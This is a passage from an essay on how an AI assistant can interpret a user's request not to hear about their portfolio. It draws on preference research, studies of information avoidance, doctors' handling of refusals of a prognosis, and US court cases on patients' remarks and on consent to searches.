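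The task encouraged these participants to write carefully. They had to spend at least a minute on it, could look back at their choices, and wrote 239 characters on average. The portfolio remark is about 60 characters long, and the user wasn't trying to instruct anyone.

Past choices had an advantage in this experiment, however, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. This is another example of the compatibility principle, since the evidence matched what the model had to predict. A record of the user opening the broker's app would help an assistant predict whether they will open it tomorrow, but it wouldn't help much with the fraud alert.

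People are also poor judges of whether their past choices or their instructions represent them better. Past choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. When participants picked which one the agent should use, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is not reliably more than chance. So an assistant can't determine which to rely on just by asking the user.

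When the two sources pointed to different lotteries and the model had both, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Assistants from different developers might therefore respond differently to the same remark and the same habits.

### Reasons people give and features they reward

People's explanations of their preferences can mislead an assistant about when those preferences apply. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of imagined emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help draft. They ranked urgency as their most important reason, but across the 16 scenarios urgency was almost unrelated to their choices, while the effort of writing the email correlated with them at 0.60.

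A rule that weighted the factors as participants had ranked them predicted 57.7% of choices. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and weights derived from the choices themselves predicted 61.3%. These differences are small, and participants had ranked effort only just behind urgency. The choices were also hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement more than it compares statements with actual behavior.

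Participants in the study seemed to want help with urgent emails when they were routine but not when they were new, although the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who says "help me when it's urgent" may be right about routine emails and wrong about new ones, and an average over both would show no effect of urgency.

Chen and colleagues used a much larger dataset, PRISM, a public dataset from 2023 in which 1,396 people said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. People's stated priorities barely predicted which measurable features of the text they rewarded, but did predict higher ratings for models that other participants saw as strong on the same quality.

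Specific requests predicted preferences about specific features. Longer answers generally earned higher ratings, but this effect was weaker for people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. The study estimated that someone who asked for brevity in every other conversation would be roughly indifferent to length rather than prefer short answers. That estimate extrapolates well beyond typical users, and the models were instructed to keep their answers to about 50 words, so "too long" meant something different from what it means now. Still, an assistant that cuts every later answer to the minimum after being told "keep it short" probably goes further than most people who say it would like.

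Such requests also did little to improve predictions of individual choices. A model with no information about the person ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding what the person had asked for in other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, and the software that searched for requests about length missed most of them, so a longer history might help more. With so little history, an assistant that is unsure what a user wants will usually do best to start from what most people want in that situation and adjust for the remark.

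### Temptation

A user's later behaviour can show that they overstated a preference. If they say they never want to hear about their portfolio and then ask about it every Monday, they may have been exaggerating, or they may be slipping back into a habit they were trying to break.

Beshears and colleagues explain such conflicts with a model in which people give extra weight to the present. A person counts costs and benefits in full if they occur now, and at half their value if they occur at any later time. Suppose that resisting the urge to check the portfolio costs the user 4 units of discomfort and brings 6 units of calm the next day. Viewed a week ahead, both lie in the future:

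−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

so the user plans not to look, and says so to the assistant. When the day comes, the discomfort is immediate and only the calm still counts for half:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

so the user looks. Nothing about the portfolio or the user's tastes has changed in the meantime. An assistant that treated the latest behaviour as the truth would conclude that the user no longer meant the remark, when breaking the plan is exactly what the model predicts for somebody who did mean it.

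*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a system learns from behaviour of this kind. It begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping the host will move the bowl away.

Their model describes the user of a media feed as two selves. The impulsive self carries on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, which happens with probability *p*. The far-sighted self can end the visit only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. While it does, an item is worth *v* to it on average, and each item takes time that would otherwise have been worth *W*. On average, a visit then works out as follows:

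- items viewed: 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- net value to the far-sighted self: (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each line, the first term covers the items the far-sighted self wanted and the second covers the extra ones. If the net value would be negative, the far-sighted self stays away altogether. With *v* set at 2 and *W* at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Pull on the impulsive self (*p*) | Lasting interest (*q*) | Items viewed | Net value |
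|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

In each of the last two rows the user views ten items, but one visit is worthless to them and the other is the best in the table. A platform that measures only visit length can't tell the two visits apart. If it keeps raising *p* because visits keep getting longer, it will reach the point where the user gains nothing, and just beyond that the user will quit without warning.

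The model concerns feeds of posts and videos, but an assistant that sends market updates and counts how often the user taps "more" would have a similar problem. It would conclude that a user who asked not to hear about the market is eager to read about it. The model assumes that the far-sighted self's preferences should take priority, but whether people's wishes about their own wishes deserve that authority is a separate question.

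There is some evidence that temptation affects which assistants people prefer. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four versions of a model in a blind comparison. Participants preferred the versions trained on people's ratings, and training on a person's own ratings added only a little to training on everyone's. But the training had also made the models more flattering, wordier and more likely to encourage a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits within a single session, which doesn't show that they would choose them for a year.

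Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a little evidence of another kind, such as asking people after a visit whether it was worth their time, or inserting a break and seeing how many leave. An assistant could ask the user, a few days after sending a market update, whether they were glad to get it. The answer would still be a stated preference, but about a specific message the user has received.

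### Habit and the options on offer

Many apparent choices are just acceptance of the default. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were. Employees could join or stay out under either system, so participation reflected the company's default more than what employees wanted.

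This weakens the case for stating an assumption and waiting for objections. A user who reads the assumption and carries on with the budget may have agreed or may not have bothered to reply, so the assistant shouldn't later treat the lack of an objection as a considered choice.

People's behaviour is better evidence of what they want once they have seen the consequences. New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay the same fee the next month. Most of the early fees resulted from mistakes. Similarly, what the user does after first receiving bad news through the assistant is better evidence than what they did before.

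If an assistant has withheld the value of a user's portfolio since March and the user still hasn't asked for it by October, the assistant can't tell from that silence whether the user is content or has forgotten that anything is being withheld.

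## What do people mean when they say they do not want to know?

People who say they don't want to know something may be protecting their mood, a surprise, their impartiality or a plan, and the scope of the portfolio remark depends on which. In surveys, people who refuse one piece of bad news usually refuse closely related news too, but their refusal doesn't predict well what they want on other subjects. This user gave no reason, so the assistant has to rely on how such refusals usually work, or ask, as doctors do with patients who decline to hear a prognosis.

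### Choosing not to know

Hertwig and Engel (2016), in *Homo Ignorans*, define deliberate ignorance as the conscious choice not to seek or use knowledge. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, in *Cassandra's Regret*, add two conditions: the person would choose ignorance even if getting the information took no money or effort, and the answer matters to them. Somebody who skips their brokerage statement because the website is slow doesn't meet the first condition, and somebody who doesn't bother to check an old account with twelve dollars in it doesn't meet the second.

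The portfolio remark meets the first condition, because the assistant would supply the news without effort or expense to the user. It probably meets the second, though a bored user might say the same about an account they hardly think about. That user wants less clutter and would still expect to hear about a theft.

Information avoidance is a broader term. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues use it for behaviour that prevents or delays getting available but potentially unwanted information, such as putting off a blood test (*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, 2025). Hicks et al. also include reducing the intensity of information (*Information avoidance*, 2024). By that definition, a user who swaps daily updates for a yearly summary is avoiding information while still receiving it. An assistant that offers only full information or none misses options like this.

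### Reasons for not knowing

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero distinguish four motives for not wanting to know something. One is to avoid painful feelings, especially about something a person can't prevent. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced but asked not to learn his result for a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease. Another is to preserve a surprise, as when some parents don't ask their unborn baby's sex. A third is to stay fair, which is why US juries usually don't hear about a defendant's earlier crimes. Ignorance can also benefit someone who would otherwise have to act or take the blame, as when a pedestrian stares at a phone and leaves everyone else to avoid the collision.

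People may also avoid information because they feel overloaded with it. Offer and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between overload and avoidance across 12 studies. Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) found in *Financial Attention* that investors who look away from falling markets also trade less in them, so looking away may keep them from selling in a panic.

Some people only want the news later. Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020, *Measuring Information Preferences*) developed a questionnaire on information avoidance and tried including questions about delay, such as setting a bill aside to open another day. They dropped those questions because the answers fitted poorly with people's other answers. This suggests that a wish to delay news may have little to do with a wish to avoid it altogether.

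For the portfolio remark, these reasons would have roughly the following effects.

| Reason | What the user wants to avoid | When the wish ends | Fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Losses and reminders of them | When the news stops hurting | Wanted if the user can still act |
| Suspense | Gains, losses and any hint of either | On the day they plan to look | Wanted |
| Fairness | The value, while it could sway a decision such as a loan to a brother | When they have decided | Wanted |
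| Avoiding responsibility | Anything they would have to act on | Perhaps never | Unwanted |
| Overload | Routine detail | When they have more time | Wanted, in one line |
| Self-control | News that could tempt them to sell | When they plan to sell anyway | Wanted |
| Postponement | Everything, for now | After some date or event | Wanted if it can't wait |

All but one of these reasons are compatible with wanting a fraud alert, so the assistant can usually give one without knowing which reason applies. The reason matters more when the news is good, because a user avoiding distress would enjoy hearing that prices had recovered, while a user saving the result for their retirement party would be annoyed.

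Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero explain the wish to avoid distress and the wish to keep suspense with one model, based on regret. Knowing an outcome *j* has a benefit *b* and an emotional cost *c*, so its value compared with not knowing is:

v_j = b_j − c_j

If the value is positive, someone who stayed ignorant would regret it by that amount. If it is negative, someone who asked would regret asking. The model assumes that people compare the worst regret each choice could bring and pick the choice where it is smaller. Here is an example with invented values:

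| What has happened | Benefit of knowing | Cost of knowing | Regret if the user hears | Regret if the user doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio up | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Portfolio down | 5 | 35 | 30 | 0 |
| Theft | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

If a user is thinking only of the market, their worst possible regret is 30 from hearing news of their portfolio and 10 from not hearing it, so they decline it. Once they think of theft, the worst regret from not hearing rises to 170, and they would rather hear everything than nothing. If the model is right, someone who refuses all news of their portfolio has probably not thought about theft. The assistant can, however, report a theft and leave out the market.

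The evidence for the model is indirect, because Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero didn't measure how much people valued each outcome. They predicted that people who avoid gambling for gains would also refuse knowledge more often. This was true for all ten questions, but the average difference was only four percentage points. The model also ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million theft counts as much as one likely to happen this week.

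### How far a refusal carries over

Interviewers asked the ten questions face to face to 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, in samples designed to match each country's population. Between 86% and 90% of the Germans would not want to know when or how they or their partner would die, or whether a new marriage would end in divorce. Between 40% and 77% also would not want to know more pleasant things, such as what they were getting for Christmas or the result of a football match they had recorded. Only about one person in a hundred wanted to know everything they were asked about.

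The interviews also show how well one refusal predicts another:

| Two things a person might refuse to know | Correlation in Germany | Correlation in Spain |
|---|---|---|
| When they will die, and from what cause | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| When they will die, and when their partner will | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| When they will die, and whether they will divorce | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| When they will die, and whether a sapphire they bought is genuine | 0.08 | 0.05 |

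A refusal therefore carries over strongly to other facts about the same event, fairly strongly to the same event in a partner's life, and only weakly to a different misfortune. Answers to the sapphire question, the only one about money, were almost unrelated to answers to the others. This is partly because far more people refused to know their date of death than refused to test the stone. In Germany, the correlation between those two answers couldn't have exceeded about 0.36 even if everyone who refused the test had also refused the date. The test also cost 50 euros, so some people may have refused it just to save money.

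The user can do something about the portfolio, unlike a date of death. If the pattern still holds, a user who doesn't want to hear that the portfolio fell probably doesn't want to hear by how much or which fund caused the loss. A theft is a different kind of misfortune, so the remark is weak evidence about whether the user would want to hear about one.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people who avoid information in one area of life also avoid it in others. Their questionnaire describes 11 situations involving money, health or other people's opinions, and respondents say whether they would want to know a particular fact in each. Among 499 people who answered it twice, the tendency to avoid financial information correlated at 0.39 with avoiding health information and at 0.48 with avoiding other people's opinions. These estimates come from a statistical model that corrects for measurement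 error, so correlations between the raw scores would be lower. At a correlation of 0.39, one tendency accounts for only 15% of the variation in the other.

Preferences also varied widely within finance. In the same study, 46% didn't want to know how much they would have had with their retirement savings in a different fund, but only 18% didn't want to know what a friend had spent on theatre tickets with their credit card. An assistant that heard the portfolio remark and stopped mentioning ticket prices would be wrong about most people. The answers were moderately stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between people's scores on the financial questions four weeks apart.

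In a larger study, 1,459 people filled in the questionnaire and decided whether to visit websites with information they might prefer to avoid. Those who scored higher on wanting information were more likely to visit the sites overall. But neither the full questionnaire nor its financial questions predicted who would look at a retirement income calculator.

The participants also answered a second questionnaire of sweeping statements, such as "I would rather not know" followed by "my finances" or "my health". The user's remark about the portfolio is much closer in wording to these statements, and people's answers to them didn't predict their choices at all.

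Two features of the study weaken these results. Visiting a website takes time, and people doing paid surveys may have declined because they weren't interested rather than because they wanted to remain ignorant. The three financial questions were also only weakly related, since their reliability score implies an average correlation of about 0.24 between any two of them. They may therefore have failed to predict the financial choice because they were a poor measure. Even so, the result doesn't support an assistant treating one remark as a general wish to avoid financial news.

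### What people do when the news is available

Investors' behaviour shows more directly what they avoid. Sicherman and colleagues studied 100,000 retirement accounts at Vanguard, a US investment company, in 2007 and 2008. They chose people who received no paper statements, so that logging in was the main way to see the balance. The typical investor logged in on 36 days over the two years and traded on one, which suggests most visits were just to look.

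Logins were 9.5% lower on the day after the US stock market fell than after other days. The drop was still about 8% after the researchers allowed for longer-term returns, news coverage and expected volatility. People who tended to avoid logging in after market falls in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008, so the habit is somewhat stable. An earlier, small study had found mixed results.

A drop of 9.5% still leaves most investors looking. Someone who bothers to tell an assistant that they don't want to know probably dislikes the news more than the average investor does.

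Investors who held only bonds logged in more when shares fell, so people seem to avoid news of their own losses rather than financial news in general. This supports interpreting the topic of the portfolio remark narrowly.

The pattern also reversed when the market fell by more than about 3% in a day, with more people logging in than after a day with no change. A user who doesn't want to hear about another ordinary bad week may want to hear about a crash. But most of the large falls came during the 2008 financial crisis. The figures are also totals across many accounts, so the people who logged in after a crash may not have been the ones who looked away after smaller falls.

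A user who says they do not want to know may want to avoid even a reminder of a loss they already know about, such as "as you know, your shares are down." *Attention Utility* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues, 2025) found that investors pay more attention to good news even when they already know it. If looking at a familiar gain is pleasant, looking at a familiar loss is probably unpleasant.

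Many people avoid medical information even when it could matter a great deal to them. Offer and colleagues combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries, and found that about 30% avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The estimates ranged from 24% for diabetes, which is manageable, to 40% for Huntington's disease and 41% for Alzheimer's, which are incurable. This fits the idea that people avoid news they can't use, but the evidence is weak. The margins of error for diabetes and Huntington's overlap, and the Alzheimer's figure is based on only three studies and could be anywhere from 2% to 81%.

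Overall, people who found a disease more threatening were no more or less likely to avoid information about it. An assistant therefore can't assume that a user will be more or less eager to hear about a bigger loss.

A genetic test can tell people at risk of Huntington's disease whether they will develop it, but figures for how many want to know depend heavily on what researchers count. The pooled avoidance rate of 40% suggests that about 60% want the result, but Ho and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of people at high risk chose to find out. In a Canadian study that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite, only about 10% of adults with a family history turned down an early version of the test.

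The gap between 60% and 7% doesn't measure how many people changed their minds, because these studies involved different groups and the pooled analysis mixes what people did with what they said they would do. Some of the gap may reflect postponement, since never booking a test is easier than refusing one. If so, the default matters here as it did for the retirement plans, and a user who never opens the broker's app might still welcome a short yearly summary from the assistant.

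### How doctors respond to a refusal

About one in five patients either don't want to discuss their prognosis or want to hear only good news, according to *Discussing Prognosis* (Back and Arnold, 2006). The paper advises doctors to start by asking why, explain that the answer will help them discuss other serious subjects, and acknowledge the patient's fear. The doctor then privately considers whether the patient needs the information for a decision they face now.

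If the patient does not need to know their prognosis now, the doctor follows their wishes and asks permission to raise the subject again, since patients can change their minds about wanting to know. If the patient does need to know, the doctor can ask whether to tell someone else on their behalf. If that isn't an option, the doctor explains why the information matters today and tries to agree on a limited disclosure.

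In one sample conversation, a patient responds to the offer of a prognosis by saying that only God knows what will happen to her. The doctor learns that her church is praying for her, and wonders if she is worried that statistics would conflict with her faith. Although she had seemed to refuse the whole subject, she turns out to want to know how often the chemotherapy works, and the doctor tells her that it shrinks the cancer in about four people out of ten.

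Another patient says, "I don't want to know if it is bad." A doctor can't follow this instruction by speaking only when the news is good, because silence would then mean bad news. In Back and Arnold's account, the doctor asks what the patient is afraid of, and they agree to return to the subject after he has talked to his wife. An assistant would have the same difficulty with a user who wants to hear only about gains. Investors who check their own portfolios can do so mostly after good days, but if an assistant reports only on good days, the user can infer that the other days were bad.

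An assistant can adapt this method when the user makes the remark by asking, "Should I leave out just the ups and downs, or everything about the account?" It might also ask whether it may check again in the new year. It should probably ask nothing more. A doctor can use an appointment to explore a patient's fears, but this user is trying to finish a budget and may have private reasons for not wanting to know.

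Back and Arnold offer expert advice and don't report a trial of the method. They say patients often fail to take in information they didn't want and may turn against a doctor who insists on giving it. This is a reason not to force the news on anyone, but it doesn't show that asking why leads to better decisions. In the conversation about chemotherapy, the patient agrees to hear more only after several gentle attempts, and a less confident patient might feel pressured.

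The effects of not knowing are also unclear. Offer and colleagues had planned to combine studies of how avoidance affects well-being and mortality, but found too little data. In a review of how doctors discuss prognosis, Hancock (2007) warns that withholding information, even with good intentions, may harm patients and their families in the long run.

### When the news calls for a decision

Back and Arnold's test is "does the patient need the information now?" One of their examples is a 44-year-old man with relapsed lymphoma who says the numbers don't matter because he will do whatever gives him the best chance. His doctor can start the next round of chemotherapy and discuss a transplant without going through his prognosis in detail. Similarly, a user who has decided not to sell before retirement doesn't need the information now.

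The form and the fraud alert do call for action, but the assistant can raise both without mentioning the market, the balance or how the portfolio is doing. It can say that the broker needs a signature by Friday. It can also say that the broker has flagged a withdrawal the user may not have made, give the amount so they can recognise it, and suggest phoning today.

Any answer about the house reveals something about the balance, but how much depends on the question. Suppose the user has $30,000 in cash and needs a 20% deposit. If the assistant says they can cover the deposit on a house costing up to $400,000, the user can work out that they have $80,000 in total, with $50,000 of it in the portfolio. If they instead ask about a $300,000 house and the assistant says yes, they learn only that the portfolio is worth at least $30,000.

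An answer about one house therefore reveals less than a maximum price would, and may be all the user needs at that stage. A "no" could still be painful, because a user who last saw a balance of $60,000 would learn that more than half of it was gone.

Before answering, the assistant can explain that the result depends on the portfolio and let the user choose between a full calculation, a yes-or-no answer, and an estimate that excludes the portfolio. Asking this need not reveal bad news, as some questions do, because the result would depend on the portfolio whether it had risen or fallen.

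### Silence and deception

When an assistant stays silent about the portfolio at the user's request, the user knows they haven't heard something and can ask for it at any time. An assistant deceives the user when it tries to give them a false belief or maintain one. The user's request not to hear a fact does not permit the assistant to make them believe the opposite.

An answer to the house question can deceive without containing a false statement. Suppose the assistant says "Your income easily covers the mortgage" and leaves out that the deposit is gone. A user who asked whether they could afford the house will take this as a yes, which is an implicature in Grice's sense. The assistant could avoid misleading them by adding "I haven't checked the deposit, because that depends on your investments."

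Back and Arnold warn that a doctor who tells partial truths has to remember which ones, or pretend not to know things they spent years learning. An assistant that says it can't see the portfolio when it can is pretending in the same way. If the user asks, it can say that it has access to the figure, has been leaving it out as they requested, and will give it if they want it. Hancock notes that some doctors avoid discussing prognosis even when the patient raises it, which means they miss a clear chance to find out whether the patient's wishes have changed.

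A broader question, such as "Is there anything I should know about?", can also be hard for the assistant to answer truthfully. A plain "no" is false if a fraud alert has arrived. If the user's investments have had an ordinary fall, "no" is arguably true, because the user has already said that they don't need to know about those. A clearer answer would be "Nothing else, but I'm still leaving out how your investments are doing." The assistant has to answer this way in good weeks as well as bad ones, or the user will soon learn that the added clause means their investments have fallen.

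Frequent reminders could make it harder for users to keep refusing information. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which people wanted information more when the gap in their knowledge had opened recently. An assistant that ends every message by mentioning what it left out may tempt the user to ask for a number they had sensibly decided to ignore. It can reduce this risk by mentioning the omission only when its answer would otherwise mislead them.

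## When do courts and doctors treat a casual remark as an instruction?

Doctors can ask patients what they meant when they declined to hear a prognosis, but some decisions arise only after the patient can no longer answer. In several American cases between 1985 and 1990, judges had to decide whether a patient's past remarks in conversation covered a treatment the patient had never mentioned. They usually wanted more than casual remarks before letting a family refuse life support, because a mistake could be fatal. But when someone agrees to a police search, courts may apply that agreement to things the person never thought about. Courts also consider what happens if the listener is wrong and who should bear that risk, which explains more of this difference than the wording does.

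### Mary O'Connor

In 1988, a New York hospital wanted to feed Mary O'Connor, a 77-year-old widow, through a tube in her nose. Strokes had damaged her brain and left her unable to swallow, and her doctor expected her to die within seven to ten days if all feeding stopped. Her two daughters, both nurses, opposed the tube because of things their mother had said over the years.

According to the New York Court of Appeals' *In re Westchester County Medical Center* (1988), O'Connor told a colleague whose father was dying of cancer that she would never want to be a burden or lose her dignity. She called it "monstrous" to keep people alive with machinery when they weren't going to get better. After her own hospital stay in 1984, she told one daughter that she would never want "any sort of life support systems". The other daughter said the subject just came up in conversation, perhaps because of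 something on the news. Nobody remembered O'Connor discussing feeding tubes, and both daughters admitted they didn't know what she would choose if refusing treatment meant a painful death.

Two lower courts sided with the daughters, but the Court of Appeals reversed them by five votes to two and allowed the tube. At the time, New York required "clear and convincing" evidence, the strictest standard in civil cases. The majority took this to mean evidence of a "firm and settled commitment" to refusing life support in circumstances like those in the case.

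The majority thought O'Connor's remarks were too common to show such a commitment. Many people say similar things after watching someone die slowly, and older people almost always say they don't want to be a burden. By Bayes' rule, a remark that nearly everyone makes barely changes the odds that the speaker has such a commitment. This helps explain why the majority gave little weight to the fact that she repeated hers for years.

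Her situation also differed from those that had prompted her remarks, which mostly followed deaths from cancer. She was conscious, in no pain and not terminally ill. She had said she never wanted to depend on others, but she had needed full-time care since 1985, and nobody claimed that this care went against her wishes.

Judge Simons, dissenting, thought O'Connor had been as clear as anyone could expect of a person without medical training. O'Connor had worked in a hospital for 20 years and nursed several dying relatives, and her clearest statement followed her own illness. If "any" life support didn't include a feeding tube, patients might have to choose in advance between a tube through the nose and one through the abdomen. O'Connor's own doctor hadn't decided which to use. Writing the wish down wouldn't solve this, because a document can be just as general as a conversation.

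The majority replied that patients needn't name a precise condition or treatment, but that it matters whether the new situation is "qualitatively different" from the one they had in mind. Simons objected that the majority gave no test for this. Both sides have a point, because a common remark is weak evidence of an unusual wish, but a rule that required the speaker to have foreseen the new situation would exclude almost every remark. An assistant that applied the majority's standard to every preference would ignore "keep it short" whenever the user moved to a new subject.

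### A lower standard for some remarks

Three years earlier, New Jersey's highest court had given casual remarks some weight. *Matter of Conroy* (1985) concerned elderly nursing-home patients who were conscious but severely and permanently impaired and had about a year or less to live. The court allowed doctors to withhold or stop life-sustaining treatment if any of three tests was met.

| Evidence of the patient's wishes | What else the decision-maker must establish |
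|---|---|
| Clear proof that this patient would have refused | No need to weigh pain against pleasure |
| Some trustworthy evidence, which may include casual remarks | Unavoidable suffering that markedly outweighs any enjoyment of life |
| None | The same, with pain so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

Under the second test, a remark too vague to decide the matter on its own can still count as evidence when the patient's interests support the same decision. The third test has an exception for patients who once said they wanted to live however much pain they were in.

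The court also said that a remark's weight as evidence depends on how long ago the person made it, how consistent, thoughtful and specific it was, and how mature they were at the time. An offhand remark by someone young and healthy would not be clear proof of their wishes 20 years later, but a considered position that someone had held for years, or had acted on in a similar situation, might be. The court added that it had been wrong in an earlier case to disregard what the patient, Karen Quinlan, had told her friends.

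This approach suits the portfolio remark better than a single standard would. A casual remark is enough reason for the assistant not to mention another ordinary fall in value, because staying silent hardly goes against the user's interests. It is not enough reason to withhold the fraud alert, because that would go against them.

### Nancy Cruzan and the cost of mistakes

At 25, Nancy Cruzan told a housemate that she wouldn't want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. About a year later, a car accident left her permanently unconscious. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. The trial court called her talk with the housemate a "somewhat serious conversation" and approved their request, but Missouri's Supreme Court found her remarks unreliable as evidence of what she wanted.

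In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four. The Court held only that the Constitution allowed Missouri to demand clear and convincing proof, not that states had to do so. It also noted that an Illinois court had found New York's version of the standard too rigid.

The Court explained that a standard of proof determines which side bears more of the risk of a mistake. If a hospital wrongly continues treatment, new evidence or a medical advance may still allow the mistake to be corrected, but nobody can reverse a death. The decision to continue Cruzan's treatment was later reversed. According to *Life and Death Choices after Cruzan*, Missouri courts found that the evidence was clear and convincing after all, and she died about ten days after the feeding stopped.

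A correctable mistake can still be cruel. In his O'Connor dissent, Simons described Charles Storar, a man with terminal bladder cancer and the mental age of a toddler. The New York court had refused to let Storar's mother stop his blood transfusions because he had never been able to form a wish about them. He spent his last days in pain and frightened by the blood in his urine.

A simple calculation shows how the cost of mistakes affects the proof an assistant should need. Let *p* be the chance that the user meant the remark to cover a particular piece of news. Suppose that wrongly withholding the news would be *k* times as bad as wrongly giving it. The expected cost of silence is then (1 − *p*) × *k*, and the expected cost of speaking is *p*. Silence is the better choice only when:

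p > k / (1 + k)

If withholding a fraud alert by mistake would be nine times as bad as giving it by mistake, the assistant should be more than 90% sure the user doesn't want it before staying silent. For an alert about an ordinary fall in value, withholding by mistake might be only a quarter as bad as giving it by mistake, so the assistant would need to be only 20% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why an assistant could be equally unsure about both cases and still handle them differently.

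The courts could treat wrongly keeping a patient alive as the safer mistake, but for an assistant, neither speaking nor staying silent is always safer. Wrongly telling a user about a market fall is harder to undo than wrongly staying silent about it, while the opposite is true of a theft.

### What made a remark count

The New York judges contrasted O'Connor with Brother Fox, whose wishes they had enforced in 1981. Fox, a member of a religious order, had discussed the Quinlan case with others in his order before he fell into the same condition as Quinlan. The three patients' statements compare with the portfolio remark as follows.

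| | Brother Fox | Mary O'Connor | Nancy Cruzan | Portfolio remark and the fraud alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker described | Life support for someone in Quinlan's condition | "Any sort" of life support | Life as a "vegetable" | How the portfolio is doing |
| Timing | More than once, the last time two months before | From 1967 until months before her first stroke | About a year before | Once, some weeks before |
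| Occasion | Formal discussions | Talks with family and a colleague | A talk with a housemate | An aside about a budget |
| Match with what happened | Nearly exact | Partial | Close on her condition, silent on feeding | Weak |
| First ruling by the state's highest court | Stop treatment | Continue | Continue | None |

None of these courts gave a formula for weighing the factors. The U.S. Supreme Court thought the evidence about O'Connor was arguably stronger than the evidence about Cruzan, yet O'Connor's daughters lost and Cruzan's parents eventually won. Judges can weigh similar remarks differently, even in the same state, and developers shouldn't expect an assistant with the same list of factors to be more consistent without further guidance.

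### Consent to a search

Courts interpret permission for a police search differently. In *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), a man agreed to let an officer search his car, and the officer opened a folded paper bag inside it. The U.S. Supreme Court asked what "the typical reasonable person" would have understood by their exchange. The textbook section *§ 16.04 Scope of Search* explains that the officer could reasonably take the permission to include containers that might hold drugs, whether or not the man had thought about the bag.

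The purpose of a search can also limit what the permission covers. In *Computer Searches and the Scope of Consent*, Welty imagines a suspect who lets the police search his house for a body but tells them to stay out of the basement. They can't go into the basement, and they can't open a shoebox upstairs either, because a body wouldn't fit in one. A user's stated reason can similarly limit how far the portfolio remark applies.

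A person's failure to object doesn't prove that they agreed. In *People v Gomez* (2005), the New York Court of Appeals reversed a ruling that had relied on a man's failure to limit a search or to object during it. An assistant should likewise be cautious about assuming that a user who hasn't complained about missing news doesn't want it.

So a general permission to search a car included a closed bag, while a general refusal of life support did not include a feeding tube. The two tests protect different interests. In the search cases, courts ask whether an officer acted reasonably, so someone who gives a vague permission bears much of the risk that the officer will read it broadly. In the life-support cases, courts ask what a particular patient wanted, and they put the risk on whoever would stop treatment. An assistant works for the user, which is a reason not to hold the user to a broad reading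 of a remark when they forgot to mention an exception. The reasonable-person test is still useful for small matters, as is Dougherty's evidence view of consent, because it lets an assistant act sensibly without proof of what the user was thinking.

### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Doctors more often ask a relative than a judge what the patient would have wanted. Relatives have usually heard the patient's remarks over many years, so how accurately they predict the patient's wishes is a useful test of how much such remarks reveal.

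The best-known estimate of how accurately representatives predict patients' wishes comes from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues. In its 16 studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and relatives or other chosen representatives tried to predict their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) puts the total at 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers. The representatives were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Those chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found a similar median accuracy of 71% for conditions that impair thinking, but individual results ranged from 33% to 100%.

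High agreement can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2013) asked 200 pairs about treatment after a stroke. For three of the choices, its results can be compared with the guesses of someone who knew nothing about the individual patient and always picked the most popular answer.

| Choice | Relative's accuracy | Accuracy of the popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
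| Clot-removal procedure or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard clinical trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

In the first row, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of relatives chose the drug. If they had answered independently, they would still have agreed 95.1% of the time, so kappa is only about 0.18. The relatives knew a great deal about these patients, but they would have predicted the patients' choices more accurately by guessing what most people wanted. That advantage comes partly from hindsight, since someone has to find out what most people want first.

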